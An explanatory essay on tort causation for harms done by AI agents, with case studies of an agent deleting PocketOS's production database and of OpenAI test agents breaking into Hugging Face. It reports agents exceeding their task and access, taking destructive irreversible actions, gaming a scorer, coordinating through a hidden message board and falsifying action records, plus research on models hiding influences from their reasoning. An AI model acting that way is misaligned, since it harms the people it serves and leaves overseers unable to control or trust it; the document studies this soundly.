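# Proving what caused a harm when an AI agent acted: logs, human approval and uncertain causation in court

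## What an AI agent does and what a claimant must prove

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop, so that the model can take actions as well as write text. The model chooses an action, the program carries it out through a software tool, and the model reads the result before it chooses again. Companies use agents to write and run code, deal with customers, book travel and keep accounts, often with nobody watching each step. When an agent deletes the wrong database or pays the wrong person, whoever bears the loss may sue to recover it.

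Such claims fall mainly under tort law, the branch of civil law that decides when one party must compensate another for harm other than a breach of contract. The person who sues is the claimant (in the United States, the plaintiff). In most tort claims, the claimant must prove that the defendant was careless and, separately, that the carelessness caused the loss. Courts have long decided both questions in cases about car crashes and botched operations. An AI agent makes these questions harder because dozens of small actions may come between a person's decision and the harm, and several companies may have shaped each action.

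### The agent loop

Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang distinguish agents from workflows in *Building effective agents*, Anthropic's guide for software developers. A programmer fixes the order of a workflow's steps in advance, whereas in an agent the model directs the process and picks the tools as it goes. The programmer Simon Willison defines an agent more briefly as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

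Suppose a bakery's bookkeeper tells an accounting agent to pay this month's invoice from the flour supplier. The agent's program sends the model that instruction and a description of the available tools. The model first outputs a tool call, which is a request for an action outside the model, in this case a mailbox search. The program runs the search and adds the email it finds to the model's next input. The email asks for $8,000 and refers to the supplier's web page for bank details, so the next tool call opens the page. The account number there differs from the one in the bakery's books. The model then outputs a call that edits the supplier's record to match the page, then another that sends the money. The bank returns a confirmation, the model reports the invoice as paid, and the loop stops.

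A week later the supplier rings to ask for its money.

These facts have several possible explanations. A fraudster may have altered the web page. The page may have been correct, and the model may have copied a digit wrongly into the record. The payment software may have matched the new number to an old payee. The bank statement would look the same in each case, so telling them apart requires the trace, the ordered record of the run's instructions, model outputs, tool calls and results. The mistake can also spread, because the false number is now in the bakery's books and will be used for next month's payment. Anthropic lists "the potential for compounding errors" among the drawbacks of letting an agent work on its own.

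Running the agent again may not show what caused the harm. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, note that these systems can behave differently from one trial to the next on the same prompt, and that distracting or hostile text in the input can change their behaviour. If an agent made a wrong payment on Monday, a correct payment in a rerun on Tuesday is therefore weak evidence about what caused the error.

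Many agents pause at set points for a person to make a decision. If the agent must stop until somebody allows the next action, the pause is called an approval gate. The bakery's agent had no approval gates.

### Who contributes to the outcome

At least five parties contributed to the loss of the $8,000. The developer trained the model. The deployer, here an accounting-software firm, built a product around it, chose its tools and allowed payments without an approval step. The user, the bookkeeper, assigned the task and did not mention that bank details must never be changed without a phone call. Tool providers supplied the mailbox connection and the payment interface. The author of the web page wrote text that went directly into the model's input. This person had no contract with the bakery or the software firm and may have been a criminal.

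One company can fill several of these roles, but often different companies fill them. According to Gabison and Xian, firms that sell agents mostly take their models from outside providers or adapt open-source ones. So the firm the bakery dealt with may know little about how the model was trained.

Kim (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a “Black Hole” for Human Agency*, objects to saying that AI "caused" such harm. Kim prefers to call the harm "AI-mediated", because people build, configure and use the system, and their conduct affects the victim through it. On this view, liability is hard to allocate because many people's conduct combines to cause the harm. That seems right for the bakery, where "the agent did it" accurately describes the last step but leaves open what each of the five parties did or failed to do.

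### Negligence

The bakery's most natural tort claim against the software firm is negligence, which has five elements. The first is that the firm owed the bakery a duty of care. Courts in many places narrow that duty when the only loss is money, so a real dispute over $8,000 might well be decided under the contract instead.

The claimant must next prove breach, a failure to take the care that a reasonable person or firm would have taken. The bakery could argue that no careful firm lets an agent change a supplier's bank details and pay the new account in the same run with no human check. Gabison and Xian borrow two further forms of breach from the law on human staff: negligent selection, which is choosing an unsuitable agent without reasonable inquiry, and negligent supervision, which is failing to monitor or control it. Breach depends on what people did and knew, so the bakery can often prove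 it from design documents and the practice of other firms, without explaining why the model chose a particular account number.

But-for causation is usually the hardest element to prove. In *Sienkiewicz v Greif (UK) Limited* (2011), an asbestos case in the UK Supreme Court, Lord Phillips restated the ordinary rule that claimants must show they would not have suffered the damage but for the defendant's wrongful conduct. This is difficult with AI agents because even a well-trained agent sometimes makes a harmful error, as Herbosch (2025) explains in *Liability for AI Agents*. Proof that a developer trained its model badly therefore does not prove that better training would have prevented the error. In a claim against a deployer, the agent is often compared with a person doing the same job, who might also have paid the wrong account.

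Proximate cause then excludes consequences too remote or unforeseeable to charge to the breach. Herbosch points out that the claimant need only show that the general category of harm was foreseeable, so a claim can meet this test even when the software is unpredictable. A misdirected payment is an obvious danger of software that can make payments. Herbosch also does not expect a developer to escape liability merely because a deployer was careless later, since carelessness that enables someone else's carelessness can itself be a tort. The last element is damage, in this case the $8,000 less whatever the bank gets back.

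The claimant must prove all of this, and in civil cases that means showing that each element is more likely than not. English lawyers call this standard the balance of probabilities, and Americans call it the preponderance of the evidence. Herbosch contrasts it with legal systems that require something near 90%. The low threshold can mislead technical witnesses. Lord Prosser, a Scottish judge quoted by the UK Supreme Court, said that when a hypothesis is marginally probable, a scientist investigates further, while a civil court treats it as proved. An engineer who testifies that a falsified page "probably" misled the agent may therefore decide the case while thinking that the inquiry has barely begun.

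### Product defect

The other main route is to sue over a defective product. Under American law, the defect can be in the manufacturing, where an item departs from its intended design, in the design itself, or in the instructions or warnings. The maker is liable for a manufacturing defect however careful it was, which is called strict liability. Design claims are usually closer to negligence, because under the leading modern statement of American law the claimant must point to a reasonable alternative design that the maker did not use.

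Herbosch expects courts to treat an imperfect model's ordinary errors as design questions, judged by reasonableness, but argues that poor training data should count as a manufacturing defect. It is also unclear whether an agent is a product at all. Gabison and Xian observe that software has features of both goods and services, and that the more autonomously an agent works, the more it resembles a service, for which courts ask whether the provider used reasonable care.

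In a product claim, the claimant must prove that a defect caused the harm, but not that the developer's conduct did. Such a claim would probably not help the bakery in the United States, where, according to Herbosch, product liability does not cover purely economic harm.

### What "black box" can mean

Problems of science, record-keeping and access each weaken a different part of a claimant's case against an AI agent's developer or user. Writers on AI liability often treat them as one problem when they call these systems black boxes and infer that nobody can prove what caused a harm.

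Kim explains that in computer science a black box is a system whose inputs and outputs are visible but whose inner workings are hidden. Even with a perfect trace, the bakery might be unable to explain why the model relied on the web page rather than the bakery's own books. This opacity mainly affects claims against the developer. It makes but-for causation and a design defect harder to prove, because nobody can easily say which change in training would have produced a different output. It protects the deployer much less, because a court does not need to know the model's internals to decide whether a reasonable firm would have installed an approval gate. The same is mostly true of whether a bookkeeper who saw the changed account number would have stopped the payment. On this point, the bakery example supports Herbosch's view that the worry about causation "should not be overstated".

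Sometimes no adequate record exists. If the software firm kept only the final payment order, nobody can tell whether the page, the model or the payment tool introduced the wrong number, so but-for causation is in doubt against every defendant. This can happen without bad faith. Anthropic warns that ready-made frameworks for building agents often add layers that obscure the underlying prompts and responses. A missing record can also strengthen the claimant's case on breach. Herbosch suggests that keeping logs is arguably already part of the care that developers and deployers owe, and that a firm without them will struggle to show its diligence. Some courts have gone further and eased the claimant's burden where the defendant's carelessness left the cause unknown.

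In other cases, a complete and legible record exists, but it is on the defendant's servers. Without access to it, the claimant may be unable to prove breach, causation or defect, or even to state them in enough detail to begin the lawsuit. The remedy is a disclosure order, which would not help if the model were opaque or nobody had kept a log. "Black-box causation" covers the difficulty of proving a cause in any of these situations, so anyone who uses the term should say which one applies.

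### The probability of causation

When the trace cannot settle what would have happened with proper care, the parties may turn to statistics. The probability of causation is the share of the risk that the breach added:

probability of causation = (risk with the breach − risk without the breach) ÷ risk with the breach

Suppose that among payments like the bakery's, where a supplier's bank details have just changed, 10% go to the wrong account when there is no approval gate and 4% do when there is one. Out of every hundred such payments made without a gate, ten go wrong, and a gate would have stopped six of those ten. The bakery's payment is one of the ten. If nothing else distinguishes it, the chance that a gate would have stopped it is (10 − 4) ÷ 10, or 60%, which meets the "more likely than not" standard.

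*Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011), a chapter in a manual for American judges, describes the same calculation for diseases and calls the result the "attributable fraction". It relates this fraction to the relative risk, which is the risk with exposure divided by the risk without. In the bakery's case the relative risk is 10 ÷ 4, or 2.5. Any relative risk above 2 gives a probability of causation above 50%, so lawyers speak of a "doubling of the risk" test. If 6% of payments would still have gone wrong with a gate, rather than 4%, the probability of causation would drop to 40% and the bakery could not prove causation from the numbers alone, even though the software firm made the same decision.

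Some courts have accepted this reasoning. In *Cook v. United States*, a 1982 case quoted in *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks*, people had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, after swine flu vaccination. The federal court held that a relative risk above two satisfied the claimant's burden on causation. Other courts are more cautious, partly because a rate in a group differs from the cause of one event. Sanders, Faigman and colleagues describe this as the difference between general causation, whether an exposure can cause such an injury in anyone, and specific causation, whether it caused this claimant's injury.

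The UK Supreme Court discussed an example similar to the approval gate. Of 100 men working in brick dust, 30 would develop dermatitis even if they showered after the shift, and 70 would if their employer provided no showers. A man who had no shower and fell ill is either one of the 30 or one of the additional 40. The formula gives a 40 ÷ 70, or about 57%, chance that he is one of the additional 40. But as Lord Rodger stressed, neither medical nor epidemiological evidence can show which group he is in, and a court could either dismiss his claim or hold that the missing shower was the more likely cause.

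Lord Phillips took up an older example in which an unseen taxi knocks somebody down in a town with three blue taxis and one yellow one. It would be wrong to hold the blue company liable only because the odds are three to one that the taxi was blue. Evidence of how carefully each company picked its drivers, or of a fresh dent in a blue taxi, would matter far more. Lord Phillips also called a relative risk of just over two a "tenuous basis" for a finding about the actual cause. In *Sienkiewicz*, the wrongful exposure had raised the victim's risk of mesothelioma, an asbestos cancer, from 24 to 28.39 cases per million. By the formula, that is about a 15% chance that the exposure caused the cancer, and the trial judge dismissed the claim because the risk had not doubled. The victim's estate eventually won, but only under a special rule for mesothelioma.

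A court would want to know where the bakery's 10% and 4% came from. Green and colleagues require that the underlying study be sound and that the claimant resemble the people in it. Results from tests on tidy invoices with attentive approvers might not apply to a busy office. The calculation also assumes that a gate never causes an error in a payment that would have gone right. If one of the four failures with a gate happened because an approver wrongly changed a good account number, then a gate would have prevented seven of the original ten failures, and the true figure is 70%.

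Evidence about the particular event can further change the probability of causation. Green and colleagues give the example of a disease with a known genetic cause. If that cause is ruled out for one patient, a relative risk below 2 may be enough to prove causation. A trace can also rule out causes. Suppose two of the four payments that slip past a gate involve forged invoices too good for any bookkeeper to spot, and the trace shows that the bakery's invoice was genuine. Excluding those two payments raises the figure from six in ten to six in eight, or 75%.

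### Carelessness without proof of cause

A claimant can prove breach without proving causation. In *Hotson*, an English case that the UK Supreme Court recounted, a hospital failed for five days to diagnose a patient's hip injury, and the health authority admitted negligence. The trial judge found a 75% chance that the permanent damage would have followed even with prompt treatment, and awarded compensation for the lost 25%. The House of Lords reversed the award because the patient had not shown that the negligence made the difference. There can also be causation without breach, as when an AI agent plainly causes a loss although everyone involved took reasonable care.

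Fault and causation are separate questions, but they are easy to confuse when an AI agent acted. A deployer may argue that nobody was at fault because nobody can say why the agent paid the wrong account, but a missing explanation does not rule out carelessness. Nor can a claimant prove that the deployer caused the loss just by showing that it was careless. The central question is whether uncertainty about causation excuses a failure to take ordinary care. It arises most sharply when the parties agree that an approval gate was missing but dispute what effect it would have had.

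## The PocketOS database deletion: a clear act with several causes

On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that provides car-rental businesses with software for reservations, payments and customer records. Nobody disputes which command deleted it, and both PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, and Railway, the cloud provider that stored the data, have published the command. They disagree about which human decisions made it possible. Crane also relies on an explanation that the agent wrote afterwards, but it is unclear what such an explanation can prove.

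### Nine seconds

The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, which Crane, the founder of PocketOS, posted on X the next day. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the software where developers test changes before customers see them, when it found a credential mismatch, meaning a login detail was wrong. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, although nobody had asked it to delete anything.

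It needed an API token for that, a string of characters that works as a key to another company's service. The agent found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but Railway accepted it for every kind of operation. The agent sent one request, "volumeDelete", and Railway's system checked the token and wiped the volume in about nine seconds. The volume held the production database, which customers were using, and its backups were deleted too.

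Accounts of the recovery conflict, and the differences affect how much PocketOS could claim. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane wrote that Railway still could not say whether recovery was possible, and that PocketOS had reverted to a three-month-old backup. That Saturday, rental firms had customers at the counter and no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. *I Violated Every Principle* (2026), published on 4 May by the cybersecurity advisory firm IANS, says that restoring from the old backup took more than three days and left large gaps. But *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) quotes Crane as saying that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, "got our data restored within 30 minutes". Cooper confirmed this to ABC News. *Victim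 of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reproduces Crane's announcement, dated 27 April, and describes the recovery as apparently complete.

These accounts mostly fit together if PocketOS first put its old backup into service and Railway then recovered the current data from offsite copies on the Sunday or Monday. IANS seems to have mistaken the first restoration for the last. The 30 minutes began with Crane's conversation with Cooper, about two days after the deletion. Crane's accounts of Cooper's response still conflict, because he first wrote that Cooper replied on X soon after the deletion that it "shouldn't be possible", but later said that Cooper stepped in "the moment he found out". If the first version is right, Railway took two days to end an outage it could have ended in half an hour.

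### Which conditions pass the but-for test

The but-for test needs a defined loss. PocketOS suffered two, first the deletion and then a weekend without current records. Some precautions would have prevented the deletion, while others would only have shortened the time PocketOS went without those records.

If PocketOS had kept the token where the agent could not read it, this request would have failed. Leaving the token within reach therefore passes the test for both losses. Crane replies that PocketOS would never have stored the token there had it known what the token could do, and that Railway gave no warning. That argument is about breach, and it may show that PocketOS behaved reasonably, but it does not change the causal link.

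The role of the token's scope is harder to assess. Crane writes that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning all-powerful. Abdelwahab, a Railway employee, replies in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that Railway already offered tokens limited to one workspace, project or environment, and that PocketOS's token had the widest scope available. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process for creating a token did not make the right choice obvious. Both may be partly right, because the limits Abdelwahab lists restrict where a token works but not what it can do there. A token confined to staging would probably have prevented the deletion. But Crane wanted the token for managing domains, and if those domains belonged to the live service, a careful person might have chosen a token confined to production, which would still have let the agent delete the production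 volume. A token that could only edit domains would have prevented the harm, but by Crane's account Railway did not offer one.

Railway's API deleted volumes immediately and without a confirmation step, while customers who deleted a volume by hand in the dashboard had 48 hours to undo it. With the same delay on the API, Crane could have reversed the deletion that afternoon, so the missing delay is a but-for cause of the lost weekend. The missing confirmation step is less clearly a cause, since an agent can answer a simple "are you sure?" by itself. Crane asks for a confirmation that an agent cannot complete, such as a text message to a person. Even then, it is unclear whether the person would have refused, because the evidence on human approval is mixed.

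Better-placed backups would have shortened the outage, though they would not have prevented the deletion. Crane complains that Railway kept a volume's backups inside the volume. Abdelwahab says the deletion cascaded to the backups and made them "look unavailable", while separate disaster copies survived. PocketOS's own precautions also matter, because in most American states a claimant's carelessness reduces the compensation without ruling it out. With an independent copy from the night before, PocketOS would have lost at most a day of bookings.

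Cursor advertised guardrails that could stop commands likely to damage a production system. A working block on this request would have prevented what followed, but Crane's post does not establish whether the feature was switched on or whether it covered a web request to Railway. Crane points to a failure in December 2025, when a Cursor employee acknowledged "a critical bug" in Plan Mode, a setting that should keep the agent from changing anything until the user approves. According to MintMCP's *Cursor AI Agent Executed Destructive Operations Despite Explicit User Instructions*, the user in that case typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and the agent acknowledged the order and then ran more commands. The episode is useful evidence that Cursor knew its limits on the agent could fail, but it does little to show that the same bug was involved in April.

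Unlike the other conditions, the written rules were a precaution that somebody did take. The rule that the agent later quoted forbade "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asked for them. Git is a program for tracking versions of code, and the request to Railway was not a git command. A rule that named databases might have stopped the agent, or it might have had no effect. Only repeated runs with the new wording could give even a rough estimate of its effect. Brinsa (2026) observes in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* that the agent broke its instructions but never exceeded the access that people had given it.

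### Why the last act need not be the only cause

At least three conditions pass the but-for test for the lost weekend: the exposed token, the missing delay and the lack of a recent independent backup. When several safeguards could each have prevented a loss, the absence of each one is a but-for cause of it. As the US Supreme Court wrote in *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), an employment case, "Often, events have multiple but-for causes." Its example was a crash that happens because one driver ran a red light and the other failed to signal a turn, in which case neither driver can avoid responsibility by blaming the other.

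Shares of causal responsibility don't have to add up to 100%. Even if the token was 60% responsible, Railway's missing delay could account for more than 40%, because each could be certain to have made the difference. A court divides the damages later, usually by comparing degrees of fault.

In a statement to ABC News, Cooper blamed a "rogue customer AI" that held a fully privileged token and called an old part of the interface. That accurately describes the last step, but it would work as a defence only if the agent's act was so unforeseeable that it should displace every earlier cause. Railway would have difficulty showing this. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, a customer asks for help with a volume deleted on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS incident. An employee replies that deletion through the API is immediate and permanent, and that the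 48-hour window covers only the dashboard. Railway was also promoting a connection for AI agents that same week. However, the thread also helps Railway, because the employee quotes documentation, which PocketOS could have read, warning customers of permanent deletion.

Passing the but-for test also doesn't establish fault. Anthropic's release of Opus 4.6 passes it, and so does Crane's decision to found the company. PocketOS would still have to prove a breach by each defendant and overcome the limits on claims for purely financial loss.

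### Responses and legal action

Within days, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to deletions through the API and also delayed the deletion of backups. Abdelwahab promised to look again at how customers choose a token's scope. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), a product notice of 1 May, gives the PocketOS deletion as the reason for the new delay. American courts generally do not let a claimant use later repairs like these to prove negligence, but the claimant may use them for some other purposes, such as showing that a precaution was feasible if the defendant disputes it.

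ABC News asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment but published none from either, and Tom's Hardware reported that it had seen no statement from either company.

Crane wrote that PocketOS had contacted lawyers, but the press reports mention no lawsuit. Neither does Wilk Auslander's *AI and the Law*, a law firm's overview that opens with the incident and treats legal responsibility as unsettled. The recovery probably made a suit less attractive, since the remaining harm was mostly a weekend of disruption. The rental firms may have a grievance too. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists PocketOS as the agent's deployer and lists both PocketOS and its customers as harmed parties.

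### The agent's "confession"

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had done it. The agent quoted an instruction never to guess and wrote that it had guessed. It had assumed, it wrote, that the deletion would affect only staging, and had not checked whether the environments shared the volume or read Railway's documentation. It added, "I violated every principle I was given." Crane calls this reply "the agent on the record, in writing".

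A human confession carries weight because the speaker remembers the act and usually has something to lose by admitting it. A language model risks nothing by confessing, and in place of memory it has mainly the transcript, which a human investigator could also read. The model answered Crane by generating a plausible continuation of the conversation, which included the question. An apology that lists broken rules is a very plausible reply to a customer who has just lost a database and demands to know why. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* makes much the same point and adds that models tend to produce text that appeases the user. Futurism warns that Crane's own story is less reliable because it leans on the agent's self-diagnosis.

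Researchers can test a model's explanations by planting an influence and checking whether it appears in the explanation. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions twice, once plain and once with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably swayed it. The hint appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning in only 25% of those cases, and in DeepSeek R1's in 39%. The team also trained models in six settings, each with a planted flaw that rewarded wrong answers. The models exploited the flaw on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the settings it appeared in their reasoning less than 2% of the time.

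That reasoning came before the answer, but explanations given afterwards can also be wrong, even when the model has no questionable shortcut to leave out. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traced the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had reached 95, the model instead described the method schools teach, adding the ones and carrying the 1.

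Other evidence suggests that a model's account of its own reasoning can sometimes be accurate. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey inserted the internal pattern for a concept into a model's computation and asked whether it noticed anything. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. Written reasoning also becomes more informative when a model cannot do the task without it. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, repeated the hint experiments in 2025 with clues that took work to use, and the models' reasoning almost always revealed that they had used them. The PocketOS agent needed several steps to find a token and use it, so anything it wrote during the search would be better evidence than its later apology.

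These experiments show that a fluent, specific explanation can be wrong, but none of them tested Opus 4.6 on a deletion, so their percentages do not give the odds that this confession is accurate. "I guessed" may be accurate, but the model might equally have confused two volume identifiers or generated the request without internally distinguishing staging from production.

A court could still use the confession for narrower purposes. It quotes a rule about git commands, and Crane says the wording is consistent with Cursor's published instructions to the model and with PocketOS's own rules. This is fair evidence that the rule was in the agent's instructions, which the saved prompt could confirm, but not evidence of how the rule affected the agent's choice of command. Investigators could also check the claim that the agent read no documentation, because a complete trace would list every page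 it opened. Crane published the deletion request and the confession but not the full trace. Investigators would also need to check the trace itself, since an agent with enough access can falsify records.

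## The OpenAI and Hugging Face intrusion: reconstructing what 1,200 agents did

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. PocketOS had known within a day which agent and command deleted its data, but for more than a week nobody knew whose agents had attacked Hugging Face. They belonged to OpenAI, which was testing how well its models could attack software and believed it had cut them off from the internet. Hugging Face, OpenAI and a team of outside researchers have since reconstructed the attack from different records. They largely agree on what the agents did but differ on why the agents did it, and they have not established which of OpenAI's decisions made the attack possible.

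### Tracing the attack to OpenAI

Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. It wrote in *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack, but said it did not know which model powered the agents.

OpenAI gives the next dates in its technical report on the incident. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. On 19 July OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert about odd activity on an internal system. Staff linked the alert to the software-attack test, but not yet to Hugging Face. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with another company, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that Hugging Face had already done so.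 Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July.

Until then, Hugging Face had a detailed record of the harm it had suffered but no defendant to name. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's later timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* put 7,677 of them on Saturday 11 July.

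Hugging Face could reconstruct so much because, while stopping the attack, its staff recovered some of the agents' logs from a computer that the agents had taken over at another cloud provider and worked through. The staff matched the commands in those logs to entries in Hugging Face's own platform logs. The agents had encrypted many of their commands, but the staff deciphered most of them with GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download and run. The staff had first tried commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

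The weakness of this reconstruction is that the agents had full control of the outside computer and could have altered or deleted its logs. Hugging Face's own logs are a good check on actions that reached its systems, but not on what the agents did elsewhere. Neither set of logs could show what instructions OpenAI had given the agents, so somebody had to look at OpenAI's records for those.

### Six days at OpenAI

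Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, went to OpenAI's offices to investigate what the agents did. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work over three visits between late July and mid-August. They interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. OpenAI did not pay them but gave them free use of its models, of which they used about $400,000 worth.

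Starting on 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each task requires an agent to attack a program through one specified weakness. OpenAI intended the agents to work alone, but they all fetched software from the same internal package store, and some discovered that they could leave messages there for others to read. The investigators received a copy of this improvised message board, which had about 1.2 million entries. Most were fragments of files. The entries made up more than 70,000 messages and files once they were pieced together.

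They also received about 1,300 traces, which included the agents' written reasoning. By matching messages to traces, they could often tell which agent had written a message and which agents had read it. About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of those took part in the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly released OpenAI model.

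The main board began late on 8 July, when an agent posted a request for ideas after concluding that its task was impossible. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted more than a thousand messages. On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the public internet and shared them. The next day, agents got into Hugging Face's servers, and more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board in that period joined the attack.

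Early on 12 July many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. The investigators suspect an outside process killed them but do not know what it was. The attack had already dwindled by the time Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

Much of this account depended on the investigators returning. OpenAI first planned a single two-day visit, which began with about 80 traces it had selected. By the second visit, the investigators had about 285, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of known steps in the intrusion. The investigators tried to trace a sample of messages back to the agents that wrote them and concluded that most of the relevant activity was missing. OpenAI repeated the analysis and estimated that the set contained only about 30% of that activity. For the third visit, OpenAI ran a simpler search for any agent that had used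 the board and supplied almost 1,200 traces, some of which the investigators already had.

To test the final set of traces, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and looked for the action that produced each one. They found the exact action for 93 and a likely author for another six. They therefore estimate that the traces cover slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the board. A claimant who receives traces selected by a defendant could run the same test if they also have an independent list of events to sample from.

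### What the agents were after

An agent's motive here means the goal it states in its written reasoning and pursues through its actions. Hugging Face inferred from its logs that the agents' motive was to steal the test's solutions. OpenAI (2026) gave the same explanation on 21 July, when it first admitted its role.

The traces suggest that the agents instead attacked Hugging Face mainly in the hope of learning how their tasks were scored. To pass a task, an agent had to submit a "flag", a piece of data that proves an attack succeeded. Within hours of the board's opening, agents had worked out how to generate the right flag for any task without attacking anything. But they had also read the ExploitGym paper and concluded from it that an automated scorer would check whether they had obtained the flag in the intended way. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents then spent most of their effort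 on making a flag look legitimately obtained.

The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when the most agents joined. It labeled 97 of them as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records. When it picked a primary motive for each agent, it picked the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully, and they consider the two motives hard to separate.

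Even so, the agents' written reasoning is better evidence than the PocketOS agent's confession, because they wrote it while they acted, before anybody had accused them. The experiments with planted hints showed that models can leave real influences out of their written reasoning, but here the agents' conduct supports what they wrote, since an agent that can already generate the answer has little reason to steal it.

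OpenAI's later publications still put more weight on solutions. Yet OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) accepts that in many cases agents were still attacking days after they had found the correct flag, because they were trying to fool a scorer that did not exist. OpenAI's actual scorer never checked how an agent had obtained its flag, so the attack gained the agents nothing. They could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

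The difference in motive hardly affects whether OpenAI was careless, because a break-in at another company is the same general kind of harm whichever part of the test the agents wanted to cheat on. The motive matters more to causation, because it suggests another precaution. If the agents had known that only the flag counted, most might have submitted it and stopped, leaving OpenAI with a worthless test result but no intrusion. Nobody has tested this. According to Wijk and colleagues, the instructions told the agents to use only the specified weakness and warned that other approaches would fail. OpenAI has not published the exact wording (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

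### Gaps and false entries

The traces give approximate start and end times for each run, but not times for individual actions. OpenAI told the investigators that it could not restore the missing timestamps with the time and computing power available, so the investigators estimated them. When agents read and answer one another, the order of events is often the only evidence of who influenced whom, so an error of a few minutes could make an agent that followed others look like the instigator.

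Most traces also lack some of the agent's activity. Some was lost when an agent's computing environment reset itself, and an unknown share of the traces end too early. The gaps are small on average, but even a small gap matters if it contains the step in dispute.

In about 7% of the traces, agents had falsified records of actions. The cases the investigators found were all small and obvious tests, but they cannot rule out subtler ones. OpenAI writes that no such attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both statements could be true if the graders and monitors read a different copy from the one the investigators received. Neither side explains the discrepancy, and a court would have to resolve it before relying on either log.

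OpenAI also limited the investigators to the period from 26 June to 13 July and to seven agreed questions, mostly about which models took part, what they did and what they wrote. The agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training, how well the safeguards worked and how well OpenAI had investigated. A claimant would most need evidence on those subjects to prove negligence, but the public has only OpenAI's account of them. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*. A commenter on LessWrong's copy objected that OpenAI had "broad editorial control" over it. The investigators state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

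Many traces ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, far too much for three people to read in six days. The investigators delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They caught it making errors, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose trace it was reading. They noticed no deliberate deception but are not confident they would have detected it. An expert witness who relied on such an analysis would face a hard cross-examination.

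These limits only slightly weaken the overall account. Hugging Face's logs, the message board and the traces come from different systems, and all three indicate that a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face over those days. The limits matter much more for any claim that one particular message or action caused the rest.

### Which conditions were necessary

Several conditions may have triggered the attack. Weaknesses in Hugging Face's systems and the credentials its users had left exposed probably pass the but-for test, as several conditions did at PocketOS. The test is harder to apply to the conditions inside OpenAI.

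**Impossible tasks.** ExploitGym estimates that agents cannot attack 30 to 40% of its programs through the specified weakness, which was unintended. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that a model had solved. That association is very strong, but it concerns discussion on the board, not the attack. Some unsolved tasks may also be difficult rather than impossible, and OpenAI found that agents with more room to reason were more likely to join the board whatever their task. Without the impossible tasks, far fewer agents would probably have looked for a way to cheat. But it took only one agent to find the credentials, and nobody has rerun the test without those tasks to see whether one still would.

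The case that the shared package store was necessary to the attack is much stronger. The store held the agents' message board and gave them access to the internet. If each agent had used a separate store with no outside connection, this attack could not have happened as it did. It is less clear whether another attack would have replaced it, because in May agents in unrelated OpenAI research had reached Hugging Face through a different service and written to it with exposed credentials. A partial fix would not have been enough, because OpenAI tightened the store's security on 5 and 6 July and the agents were using it to communicate again by 8 July.

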